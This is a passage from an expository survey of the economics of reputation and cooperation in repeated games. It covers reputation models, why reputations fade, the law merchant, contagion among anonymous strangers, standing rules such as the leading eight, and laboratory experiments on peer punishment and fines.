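Greater patience does not reduce the seller's loss, which is 20% at any δ for which the scheme works. At δ = 0.99, x falls to about 0.025, but the value of trade is still only 80 instead of 100. Buyers can exclude a more patient seller less often because it has more to lose, but each exclusion destroys correspondingly more value. The expected loss after a bad signal has to be 2 in every case, and an honest seller incurs it a tenth of the time. Better evidence would reduce the overall loss, to under 2% if honesty led to a bad signal only 1% of the time.

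More elaborate patterns of trust and distrust need not do better. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, analyse a similar game in which a long-lived agent with the running example's payoffs faces a new partner every round. If a good signal follows cooperation with probability p and defection with probability q, a patient agent's average equilibrium payoff cannot exceed 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), provided 2p > 1 + q. With the seller's error rates, p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, so the limit is 1.8 instead of 2, again a loss of 0.2 per round.

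A refund could avoid the waste. Suppose the seller pays the buyer 2 after each bad signal. Cheating then adds 1 to the refunds the seller pays on average, which equals its gain from cheating. An honest seller still pays 0.2 on average, which buyers can cover through a higher price. Everyone can see whether the seller pays the refund, so buyers can end trade with certainty if it doesn't. At δ = 0.8, refusing would save the seller 2 but lose it future trade worth 4, so it pays the refund and trade never has to end.

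Long-lived agents can do something similar without money. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to noisy signals. Its central condition is that, for any two agents, a deviation by one affects the signals differently from a deviation by the other. Agents can then shift future payoffs from the likelier culprit to the other agent, much as a fine paid to the victim does, instead of hurting everyone. A cartel fails the condition if the price depends only on total output, because nobody can tell from a low price who oversold. Holmström's teams have the same problem. The result also fails if some agents play only once, as Cripps and colleagues point out, because those agents can't be compensated later.

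### Reputation as a belief about type

In the seller example, buyers know the seller has been honest even after a bad signal, because in equilibrium it never cheats. They stop trading only because the scheme requires it. Past conduct can also matter because it is evidence of a hidden type. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, developed this idea in 1982 to resolve a puzzle about a chain store.

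The store faces a known number of possible entrants, one at a time. If an entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets 2. If it comes in, the store can fight, which gives each of them −1, or give way, which gives the store 0 and the entrant 1. The store would give way to the last entrant, since there is no later one to deter. By the same backward reasoning as before, it gives way to all of them, so every entrant comes in. But it seems odd that an entrant that had watched the store fight 100 others should expect it to give way.

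Suppose instead there is a small chance that the store is a type that always fights, a case Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 9*, from a graduate course at MIT. The last entrant stays out if it puts the chance of the fighting type above one half. In the round before, an ordinary store therefore has a reason to fight, because a fight raises the last entrant's belief that it is the fighting type. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that a fight would raise this belief to one half. By Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, the total chance of a fight is then twice the current belief, so the second-to-last entrant stays out if its belief is above one quarter. The threshold halves again with each earlier round. If the initial belief is 1%, every entrant stays out until only six remain, whether the game starts with 20 entrants or 1,000.

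The prediction depends on which type the modeller chooses. A small chance that the store always gives way would not change the outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, with a suitable choice of unlikely type, a long but finite game can support any payoffs that patient agents could sustain in an endless one. Early reputation models thus gave precise answers only because they assumed specific types.

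In papers of 1989 and 1992, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a prediction that doesn't depend on such a choice. They let the others consider many types possible, as long as one of those types always takes the action the agent would most like to commit to. Suppose the long-lived agent again has the running example's payoffs, and each new partner sees all the agent's past actions and cooperates only if it thinks the agent is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Each time the agent cooperates with a partner that thought this less than 50% likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability partners assign to the agent being the type that always cooperates. A probability that starts at 1% can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, so if the agent always cooperates, at most six partners can refuse to cooperate.

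In the worst case the agent earns 0 in the first six rounds and 2 in every round after that, an average of 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. It can always choose to behave this way, so no equilibrium can give it less. More generally, if the initial belief is μ and partners trust whenever they put the chance of good conduct at q or more, the number of bad rounds K is at most log μ / log q. The average payoff is then at least

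(1 − δᴷ) × (worst payoff) + δᴷ × (payoff when others trust it).

This rules out permanent defection and the other bad equilibria that the folk theorem allows for a patient agent. Partners only need to believe that the agent will act like the committed type, even if they don't believe it is that type.

The 1992 paper extends the result to noisy signals. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, the agent's average payoff in every equilibrium approaches 2 as the agent becomes more patient. Without uncertainty about its type, it could get at most 1.8. Partners who have come to expect cooperation don't need to punish a bad signal, because even a cooperative agent occasionally produces one.

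Sanctioning and signalling therefore work differently, although both give an agent a reason to protect its record. A sanction requires agents to agree on which conduct to punish, and to carry out the punishment even when they believe the accused is innocent. With signalling, each partner acts on its own forecast of the agent's conduct. Signalling can also sustain good conduct in a game with a known end, where the threat of retaliation unravels. But it works only if partners have some doubt about the agent's motives. If they are certain that an agent only pursues its own payoff, and know what that payoff is, they can't learn anything new about its type from its record.

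The payoff bound also depends on whom the agent deals with. *Lecture 9* explains that a long-lived partner may hesitate to trust the agent where a passing customer wouldn't, because it has to consider how the agent will react once it does. If it suspects that the agent will then turn on it, no amount of earlier good conduct can reassure it. Two equally patient agents who are both trying to build a reputation can end up with low payoffs even if they want the same outcome. The bound is therefore more likely to hold for a firm with many customers than for two agents who face only each other. The firm must also expect to stay in business for a long time, an assumption that *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) identifies as crucial.

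### Why reputations fade

Cripps and colleagues proved in a 2004 *Econometrica* paper that an agent cannot keep such a reputation forever if others observe its actions only through noise. Suppose buyers are 99.9% sure that a seller is a type that is always honest, and think any other type would cheat. With the signal probabilities used above, one bad signal lowers their belief only to about 99.4%. A seller with such a strong reputation loses almost nothing by cheating once, so an ordinary seller eventually cheats. But the lapses continue, and buyers almost surely learn in the end that the seller is not the honest type.

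The seller cannot avoid this by resolving never to cheat. If buyers expected an ordinary seller to be as honest as the committed type, they could learn nothing from the signals about which type they faced. Their belief would stay the same whatever happened, so the seller would have no reason to be honest. The argument applies to any reputation for conduct that the agent would not choose in a single round. It requires noisy signals, because under perfect observation a single lapse reveals that the agent is not the committed type, and fear of that can preserve a reputation indefinitely.

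This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which concerns the average payoff from the start of the game. A patient seller may keep a good reputation for so long that its eventual collapse barely affects this average, although buyers who arrive after the collapse are worse off.

Reputations can last if something keeps renewing uncertainty about a player's type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, describes a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a competent firm can make a costly effort and an inept one cannot. Each round, the firm's type may be redrawn, for example because the owner changes. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always makes the effort. Reputation works best when types are sometimes redrawn, but not every round. If types never change, a long run of good results makes a firm's reputation so secure that the firm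 can slack off, which undermines the equilibrium. If types are redrawn every round, a good result today doesn't affect what customers expect tomorrow.

Limited memory can also renew the doubt. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers see only a seller's last K actions. A seller with a clean record over those K rounds exploits its customers, then behaves well until its record is clean again, and repeats the cycle indefinitely. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) finds that competition between long-lived agents can also sustain a reputation.

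The kind of evidence customers receive affects when an agent makes an effort. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's 2013 model, which *Lecture 10* also covers, a firm can invest in quality, but customers learn about that quality only from occasional events. If the events are breakthroughs that prove high quality, the firm invests when its reputation is poor and stops when it is good. If they are breakdowns that prove low quality, the firm keeps investing when its reputation is good, to protect it, and stops when it is poor. A monitor that detects only failures may therefore do little to improve agents who already have the worst records.

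### When concern for reputation does harm

In all these models, a better reputation comes from conduct that benefits others. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, showed that an agent may instead have to act against others' interests to gain a good reputation.

Motorists bring their cars to a mechanic one after another. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2, while staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. A bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them.

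Suppose a mechanic has replaced so many engines in a row that one more would make motorists stay away for good, and the next car needs a new engine. If a good mechanic replaces it, he earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 now, but proves that he isn't the bad type and earns 1 in every later round. He prefers the tune-up if δ is above 3/4.

The motorist can foresee this. Whatever the car needs, a good mechanic would do a tune-up and a bad one would replace the engine. Either way, the repair is wrong half the time and the motorist loses 0.5 on average, so she stays away. Motorists therefore stop coming after one fewer engine replacement, which gives the good mechanic the same temptation one replacement earlier. The argument repeats until nobody hires him. This holds even if bad mechanics are very rare, as long as motorists always hire a mechanic who has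 proved himself good. Without that assumption, some equilibria involve occasional hiring, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

Fudenberg and Levine's bound suggests that letting motorists believe the mechanic might be a type who always makes the right repair would be a remedy. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine found in 2008 that a small chance of this type doesn't help. With the payoffs above, a chance of more than one third is enough to bring motorists in, since they then gain on average even if every other mechanic is bad. When both types are rare, the reliable type must be vastly more likely than the bad one for the remedy to work. Motorists who stay away also learn nothing, so the mechanic cannot correct a mistaken belief.

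The damage depends on the motorists' short horizon. Ely and Välimäki show that it can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. For example, a firm with a fleet of cars can accept a few doubtful repairs to learn whether the mechanic is honest.

Hidden information does not always have this effect. In *Marginal Reputation* (2024), Luo and Wolitzky study an agent who observes private signals before acting, while others see only the actions. Observers can learn how often the agent takes each action, but not whether its actions fit its signals. The agent can still secure its commitment payoff if observers can statistically distinguish the possible committed types and, roughly, if the agent would have no reason to match actions to signals differently while keeping the same frequencies.

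Customers can also reward the wrong conduct directly. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that motorists in California's vehicle emission inspections were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Inspectors who want repeat business therefore have a reason to be lenient, even though the inspections exist to protect other people from air pollution.

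### Short memories and erased records

Fudenberg and Levine assumed that customers see an agent's entire history. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022), each customer sees only how many times a seller worked hard or shirked in the last K rounds, not the order. A patient seller can still secure its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1. The result requires that hard work cost the seller less when customers trust it than when they don't. A seller willing to work to regain trust would not have shirked while it was trusted, because work cost it less then. Customers can therefore rely on a clean record, even a short one. Liu and Skrzypacz assumed the opposite, that a seller gains more by exploiting customers who trust it, which is why their sellers go through cycles.

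Longer memories can even make customers worse off. Suppose customers will buy if the chance of shirking is at most 20%, and a seller shirks once every ten rounds. If K is 10, every customer sees that the seller shirked once in the last ten rounds, but not when. She puts the chance that he will shirk this time at 10% and buys, so he can keep shirking. If K is 3 and the seller shirks every third round, she puts the chance at one third and refuses. When memories are longer, more customers see each instance of shirking, but each has less reason to react to it. Pei proves that customers do almost as well as possible in every equilibrium only if K is below a certain cutoff.

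A record that the agent can edit causes more serious trouble. Online sellers, for instance, sometimes pay customers to withdraw bad reviews. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) considers firms that can erase an action for less than it costs to supply high quality. Customers see what remains of the record, but not how much is missing. Some firms are honest and never erase anything, while the rest are opportunistic. An opportunistic firm can erase the bad actions that would expose it, so customers have to judge firms by the length of their good records.

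Opportunistic firms still have a reason to supply high quality for a while, because a longer record brings more trust. But if firms usually survive for many years, customers expect an honest firm to have a very long record and distrust any firm with a short one, so trust takes a long time to earn. Pei shows that when firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm's average payoff from the start is at most (1 − δ)c/δ, where c is the cost of erasing an action and δ combines patience with the chance of survival. If c is 0.5 and δ is 0.99, that is about 0.005, compared with 1 for an honest firm that customers trust completely. An honest firm with the same payoffs does no better, since an opportunistic one could imitate it. Payoffs are this low even when only a few firms are opportunistic.

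Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds a similar problem in large populations whose members meet a new partner each round. An agent who can erase bad signals never has to let its standing fall, so it will cooperate only if this raises its standing by enough to make up for the payoff it loses by cooperating. Because standing has a maximum, an agent can profitably cooperate only a limited number of times. Very long-lived agents either cooperate rarely from the start or spend most of their lives at the maximum, where they defect. A longer life can therefore destroy cooperation, whereas a higher δ makes it easier to sustain in the ordinary repeated game.

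Agents with lives of moderate length can sustain some cooperation if cooperating lowers an agent's payoff less when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. Newcomers then cooperate with seniors, who have cooperated at least once and now defect against everyone. If agents live too long, seniors become so common that they mostly meet one another, and newcomers gain too little from becoming seniors to make cooperating worthwhile. In the running example, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, so Pei's analysis rules out cooperation at any lifespan in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in the agents' payoffs.

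## Sanctions by peers and communities, from 1990

When two agents meet every round, the victim of a defection can retaliate. If partners keep changing, the victim may never meet the culprit again, so other agents have to do the punishing. But they may not know what the culprit did, and they have little reason to act if punishing lowers their own payoffs.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that agents who change partners can still sustain cooperation if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Under one of its rules, an agent that defects regains good standing by cooperating in its next match while the new partner defects against it. The new partner has an incentive to do so because defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff. If it cooperates instead, its own next partner punishes it. With the running example's payoffs,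 the rule works if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as when the same two agents meet every round.

Medieval merchants often dealt with strangers from distant towns and did not have this information. If agents learn nothing about a partner's past and cannot affect how later partners treat them, cheating every time is the only equilibrium.

### The law merchant

By the end of the 11th century, the law merchant, a code that traders had developed for themselves, governed most commerce in Europe. Its judges, often merchants themselves, could not seize the property of a trader who had gone home. Milgrom and colleagues built a model to explain why traders still obeyed them.

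They use a prisoner's dilemma that matches the running example if you subtract 1 from every payoff. If both traders are honest, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0, the same as not trading. Each meeting has four steps.

1. **Query.** Each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. **Trade.** If both have queried and neither has an unpaid judgment, both are honest. Otherwise they don't trade.
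3. **Appeal.** A trader who queried and was then cheated can pay to bring a case, and the judge finds out what happened.
4. **Judgment.** The judge awards damages to the victim. The culprit can refuse to pay, but the judge then puts the unpaid judgment on record.

Suppose a query costs 0.2, an appeal costs 0.5, damages are 1.5 and δ is 0.8. In the last step, a culprit pays the damages because an unpaid judgment would end its trade for good, and that trade is worth 3.2 (0.8 a round over an expected four more rounds). A victim therefore appeals, spending 0.5 to collect 1.5. Traders are honest because cheating gains them 1 and then costs them 1.5 in damages. They pay 0.2 for a query because nobody will trade with them otherwise.

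The most important step is the query, in which a trader checks a partner's record. Checking helps to deter cheating against everybody else, so each trader would like to leave it to others. The judge overcomes this by allowing only traders who have made the query to appeal.

If damages pass from culprit to victim without loss, the system works when

value of future trade ≥ damages ≥ the larger of the gain from cheating and the cost of an appeal.

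Here damages can be anywhere from 1 to 3.2. If they were higher, a culprit would rather leave the market than pay, so victims would stop appealing and cheats would go unpunished. Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, the only cost traders bear is the query fee, and the other costs can be large without doing harm. In one of the paper's examples, the system still works at δ = 0.9 even though cheating is seven times as profitable as honesty, an appeal costs three times the profit from an honest trade, and half of any assets a culprit hands over are lost on the way.

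A judge might threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium that prevents this, in which a trader who pays once expects the judge to demand money at every later meeting. The trader therefore prefers to refuse and miss one round of trade, and the judge loses a fee. With the numbers above, this requires δ to be at least 0.69. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from selling a clean record to a guilty trader, who can use it to cheat the next partner and share the proceeds with the judge. They did not solve that problem.

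The paper presents the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200, as an example of such a system. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) concludes that public authorities, not private courts, enforced contracts there. The model's logic doesn't depend on this history, but without the fairs there is much less evidence that private judges supported trade on such a scale by themselves.

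### Contagion among strangers

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, asked whether a community could sustain cooperation with no judge and no records. His agents can't recognise one another and know only what has happened to them. Each cooperates until it meets a defector and then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the community, and eventually others defect against the agent that started it.

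In a community of four, suppose agent A defects against B. A and B then have a two-thirds chance of meeting the other two agents in the next round, after which all four defect forever. With the running example's payoffs, this threat deters the first defection if δ is at least about 0.69. The threshold is higher than 1/2 because A may exploit a second victim before being punished.

Contagion only works if B passes it on, and Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that B might not want to, because defecting hastens a collapse that will hurt B too. In the running example, B defects anyway, because it gains 1 at once and slowing the collapse is worth at most 0.44. But suppose defecting gained an agent only 0.1. Cooperating for one more round would have a two-thirds chance of leaving one agent uninfected, and B would then have a one-third chance of meeting that agent next and cheating it for 1.1.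 This prospect is worth 0.24 to a patient agent, so B would keep cooperating and the original threat would not be credible.

Kandori's solution was to assume that an agent loses so much by cooperating with a defector that nobody who has met one cooperates again. Pei notes that this loss has to be implausibly large in a big community. Cooperation is also fragile, because one mistake ends it for everyone.

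*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solves both problems with a public lottery after each round, which sometimes declares an amnesty and returns all agents to cooperation. When amnesties are more likely, an infected agent gains less by slowing the contagion, so it is more willing to defect. If they are too likely, an agent gains by defecting first. Ellison sets the probability so that an agent in a fully cooperative community is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once others are infected, each new infection does less extra harm because the contagion would have reached many of the same agents anyway, so an infected agent strictly prefers to defect. If agents are patient enough, this works for any prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation also recovers from occasional mistakes at the next amnesty.

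Agents can even do without the lottery by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and keeping a separate state for each. The next round of each game is ten rounds away, so an agent with δ = 0.97 weighs it as if δ were 0.74. Spreading the rounds out lowers the weight on the future to a level where agents are willing both to cooperate at first and to punish later.

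People seem to dislike indiscriminate punishment. In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari (2009) had anonymous subjects interact repeatedly in small groups, with no fixed end. The groups could sustain cooperation, but most subjects punished selectively instead of punishing everyone after one defection.

### A few agents who always defect

Ellison warned that contagion would fail if one "crazy" player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no other strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous population if each agent has even a small chance of being such a player.

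Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of being permanent defectors. About 100 of them will be, but nobody knows the exact number. If a rational agent decides to defect in every round, the community behaves just as it would with one more permanent defector. Since 101 defectors are almost as likely as 100, the community can't treat the two cases very differently on average, so the agent's decision has little effect on how others treat it. In equilibrium, permanent defectors must therefore earn about the same as rational agents, or rational agents would copy them. Since a defector earns more than a cooperator in every round, this is possible only if rational agents hardly ever cooperate.

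With the running example's payoffs, the paper's bound implies that rational agents, however patient, cooperate at most 16% of the time in this population and at most 1.6% of the time in a population of a million. The bound does not limit cooperation in this game if the community expects only about one permanent defector.

Identifying agents allows more precise incentives but may not be enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that a large population whose members can recognise one another still can't provide a public good voluntarily if some of them never contribute. Rewarding contributors with money doesn't help, but the group can provide the good if it can penalise those who refuse to contribute.

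### What a record must contain

Agents need a record of each partner's past in order to punish only culprits. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied the simplest kind, called image scoring, in 1998. In their simulations, agents met at random and one could help the other at a cost to itself. Helping raised an agent's public score by 1, and refusing lowered it by 1. Agents that helped only partners with good scores could take over the population. Nowak and Sigmund showed that the chance of knowing a partner's score has to exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit, a ratio of 1/2 in the running example.

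Under image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector by refusing to help it saves 1 unit of payoff but lowers its own score. If its next partner refuses to help it because of that lower score, it loses 2, so a self-interested agent would rather help everybody. In the simulations, agents that helped indiscriminately spread until defectors could exploit them, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles.

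The remedy is to excuse justified refusals. Robert Sugden had proposed in 1986 that agents should lose their good standing only by refusing to help someone in good standing. In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa published a systematic search of rules that classify every agent as good or bad. They paired each rule for judging agents with a rule for when to help. The judging rule sets an agent's new standing based on its action, its previous standing and its partner's standing. Of the 4,096 possible pairs, only eight kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by agents who behaved differently. These pairs, known as the leading eight, share the following judgements.

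| Agent's standing | Partner's standing | Agent's action | New standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | Helps | Good |
| Good or bad | Good | Refuses | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good |

An agent in bad standing can regain good standing by helping a good partner, and a good agent loses no standing by punishing a bad one. The eight differ only in the remaining cases, such as how to judge a good agent that helps a bad one.

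These rules need much more information than image scoring. To judge a refusal, observers must know the partner's standing, which depends on what the partner did, to whom, and that agent's standing at the time. Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky (2021) asked how much of this information is necessary in large populations whose members come and go. They found that patient agents can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if an agent's record can depend on the actions of both agents in a match, but may sustain none if it depends only on the agent's own actions.

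In the running example, an agent gives up 1 by cooperating, whoever its partner is. If its record shows only its own actions, it also earns the same credit for cooperating with anybody. An agent that strictly prefers to cooperate with cooperators therefore also strictly prefers to cooperate with defectors, so nobody punishes defectors. Such records can work if an agent gives up more by cooperating when its partner defects than when its partner cooperates, because agents are then more reluctant to cooperate with defectors. The result covers strict equilibria in which two partners never settle on an outcome if another available outcome would be better for both.

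Often a record shows only that a joint venture failed, without showing who was at fault. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, assume that a venture succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and never succeeds otherwise. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each partner on average, mutual defection is worth 0, and an agent gains g by defecting against a cooperator. Under the same restriction on what partners settle for, cooperation is possible only if

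p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)².

In the running example, g is 1, so p would have to be 1 and any noise rules out cooperation. When g is 0.25, a community's best possible average payoff is 0.92 if p is 0.9, but only 0.65 if p is 0.7. Two permanent partners could average 0.97 and 0.89 in the same two cases. Both arrangements must sometimes punish an honest failure, but in a community, an agent under punishment also spoils the records of the cooperators it meets, and some of them are then punished too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings, such as exchanges of advice, and that fixed partnerships have the advantage when defecting is more tempting.

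### When opinions differ

The leading eight also depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. Suppose X helps Y, but Z mistakes this for a refusal and decides that X is bad. Z later refuses to help X and thinks this is justified. The others still think X is good, so they decide that Z is bad and refuse to help it. Z thinks these refusals are unjustified and decides that the others are bad too.

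Hilbe and colleagues simulated this problem in 2018. Agents formed private opinions from observations that were sometimes missing or mistaken, and the leading eight strategies competed with agents that always helped or never helped. Most of the eight were no longer stable. Even when one survived, frequent errors could considerably reduce cooperation.

Some rules do better because they help observers who disagree come to agree again. Under a rule called stern judging, helping a bad agent is as blameworthy as refusing to help a good one. If two observers disagree about an agent Y, they must also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses Y. Simple standing is more lenient and treats all help as good, so both observers approve of anyone who helps Y. Yuma Fujimoto and Hisashi Ohtsuki proved in 2023 that simple standing can remain stable when opinions are private, but stern judging cannot.

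Researchers have proposed several other repairs. Arunas Radzvilavicius and colleagues (2019) had observers judge an agent by the agent's opinion of its partner instead of their own, though observers would need some way to learn that opinion. Laura Schmid and colleagues (2023) replaced the two labels with a finer scale, so that a single mistake seldom turns a good agent into a bad one. In 2024, Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues found that agents could cooperate without sharing opinions if they looked at two of a partner's past actions and forgave one bad action. Agents can also gossip until they agree, or leave the judging to a public institution. An institution restores a common record most directly, but, as with the law merchant, the record-keeper might take bribes.

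### The second-order free rider

Refusing to help saves an agent money, but other punishments, such as confronting an offender or destroying his property, leave the punisher worse off. Suppose three agents would all like a fourth to stop defecting, and any of them can spend 1 unit to take 3 units from it. Each would prefer that the other two did so. An agent who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. If enough agents do this, defectors go unpunished and cooperation collapses.

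Robert Axelrod suggested in 1986 that agents should also punish anyone who fails to punish. In his simulations, a norm of cooperation took hold with this "metanorm" and collapsed without it. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and found that the norm usually collapsed if the simulation ran for long enough. A more basic difficulty, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992, is that such punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, as in the folk theorem, including behaviour that harms the whole group.

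Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) instead made punishment benefit the punisher. In their model, agents first decide whether to contribute to a shared project and later have chances to help one another. Nobody helps an agent who didn't contribute. An agent that withholds this help keeps what it would have given up and doesn't lose standing, so there is no second-order free rider. This works only if agents value the help enough to fear losing it and everyone knows who contributed.

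A group can also collect money for enforcement in advance. Under peer punishment, second-order free riders can't be identified while everybody cooperates, because there is nobody to punish. If agents have to pay into an enforcement fund before each round, the fund's managers can see who hasn't paid and fine them too. Sigmund and colleagues showed in 2010 that such funds can be more stable than peer punishment for this reason, although the group has to pay for them even when nobody offends.

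The fund's managers, or any other specialist enforcers, then need a reason to punish offenders. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation*, the community withholds cooperation from enforcers who don't punish. If enforcers are effective enough, it is best to leave the punishment of ordinary offenders entirely to them. If the community stopped cooperating after every ordinary offence, enforcers would have less future cooperation to lose and would be less willing to punish.

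### Experiments with peer punishment

Theory implies that a self-interested person who will never see an offender again won't pay to punish him. Experiments show that many people do.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of eight draw repeatedly on a shared resource that yielded less if they overused it. In a version with high stakes, groups that could neither talk nor punish earned about 21% of the maximum possible gain from the resource. When people could pay a fee to fine one another, groups earned 37%, or 9% after subtracting fees and fines. Groups that could talk once and then chose to adopt fines earned 93%, or 90% after these costs. They had agreed on how much each member should take, so they rarely needed to fine anyone.

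Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used a simpler game that later became standard. Each of four people receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 to every member, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but someone who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44.

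In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2000 experiment, people chose how many tokens to contribute to a group project. They played ten rounds with punishment, in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions, and ten rounds without it. When groups changed every round, people contributed an average of about 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it. When groups stayed together, contributions rose to around 90% by the last round with punishment, compared with less than 20% without it.

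People in fixed groups may have punished because they expected to benefit later. The 2002 experiment ruled this out by ensuring that no two of its 240 students met twice. A student could spend 1 token to take 3 from another group member. Withholding all 20 tokens gained a player 12, so the other three members could cancel the gain by spending 4 in total. About 84% of the students punished at least once. 39% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and 59% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishments largely to anger at free riders, which most subjects reported when asked about hypothetical cases. Designers of artificial learners can't count on this motive unless training produces it.

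The effects of punishment also depend on its price and on how long the game lasts. Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann (2008) varied how much a punisher could take from a target for each unit spent. Contributions rose with this ratio. When it was too low, contributions still declined over time and groups earned less than they would have without punishment. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of ten and fifty rounds, and found that punishment clearly raised earnings only in the longer ones. Fines reduce earnings in the early rounds, but once people expect them, they contribute and the fines become rare.

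Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had people in seven populations of twelve choose, before each of thirty rounds, between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Only about a third chose the sanctioning group at first. Contributions in that group then rose towards the maximum, while those in the other group fell almost to zero. By the end, more than 90% had chosen the sanctioning group. Many newcomers who had contributed nothing before began to contribute as soon as they joined. However, the experimenters guaranteed that sanctions worked and that anyone could move freely between groups, which few real communities can do.

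### Retaliation and punishment of cooperators

In most of these experiments, the target of a punishment couldn't respond to it directly. Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which people could punish those who had just punished them. Targets retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions fell, and groups earned less than groups without punishment.

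People also punish cooperators without such provocation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the standard game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in fixed groups for ten rounds. In cities such as Boston, Copenhagen and Melbourne, people mostly punished those who contributed less than the punisher. In others, including Muscat and Athens, they frequently punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. The victims often responded by contributing less. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with weaker civic norms and less trust in the rule of law, though a comparison of 16 student groups can't establish causation. Some of this punishment may have been revenge, since players could not see who had punished them earlier and may have suspected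 the high contributors.

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) studied who gains from punishment in an experiment where 104 people in Boston played repeated games in pairs, with a three-quarters chance of another round. They could cooperate, defect or pay 1 to make their partner lose 4. The option to punish made cooperation more frequent but did not raise average earnings, and the people who earned most hardly ever used it. They tended to answer defection with defection, which punishes the partner at no extra cost. When Jia-Jia Wu and colleagues (2009) ran a similar experiment with students in Beijing, the option to punish did not increase cooperation, and in one version reduced it.

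A group should be cautious about letting every member punish others at will. The groups that did best in Ostrom's experiment first agreed on what counted as an offence. But a shared rule doesn't protect a punisher from revenge, so a group may also need to punish collectively or conceal who ordered a fine.

### When a fine becomes a price

A formal fine can also weaken the informal sanctions already in place. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a few dollars) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals eventually rose to about twice their earlier level and stayed there even after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such change at the four centres that never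 introduced a fine.

This result is consistent with the deterrence condition if the fine changed the other losses that parents expected. Suppose a parent used to feel embarrassment worth 15 shekels when a teacher had to wait. If paying 10 shekels makes lateness feel like a service the parent has bought, the embarrassment disappears and the total loss falls from 15 to 10. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents had not known how the centre would react to persistent lateness, and they inferred from the small fine that nothing worse was likely to happen. Either explanation could account for why lateness remained high after the fine ended, because parents don't immediately recover their old sense of obligation or forget what they have learned about the centre.

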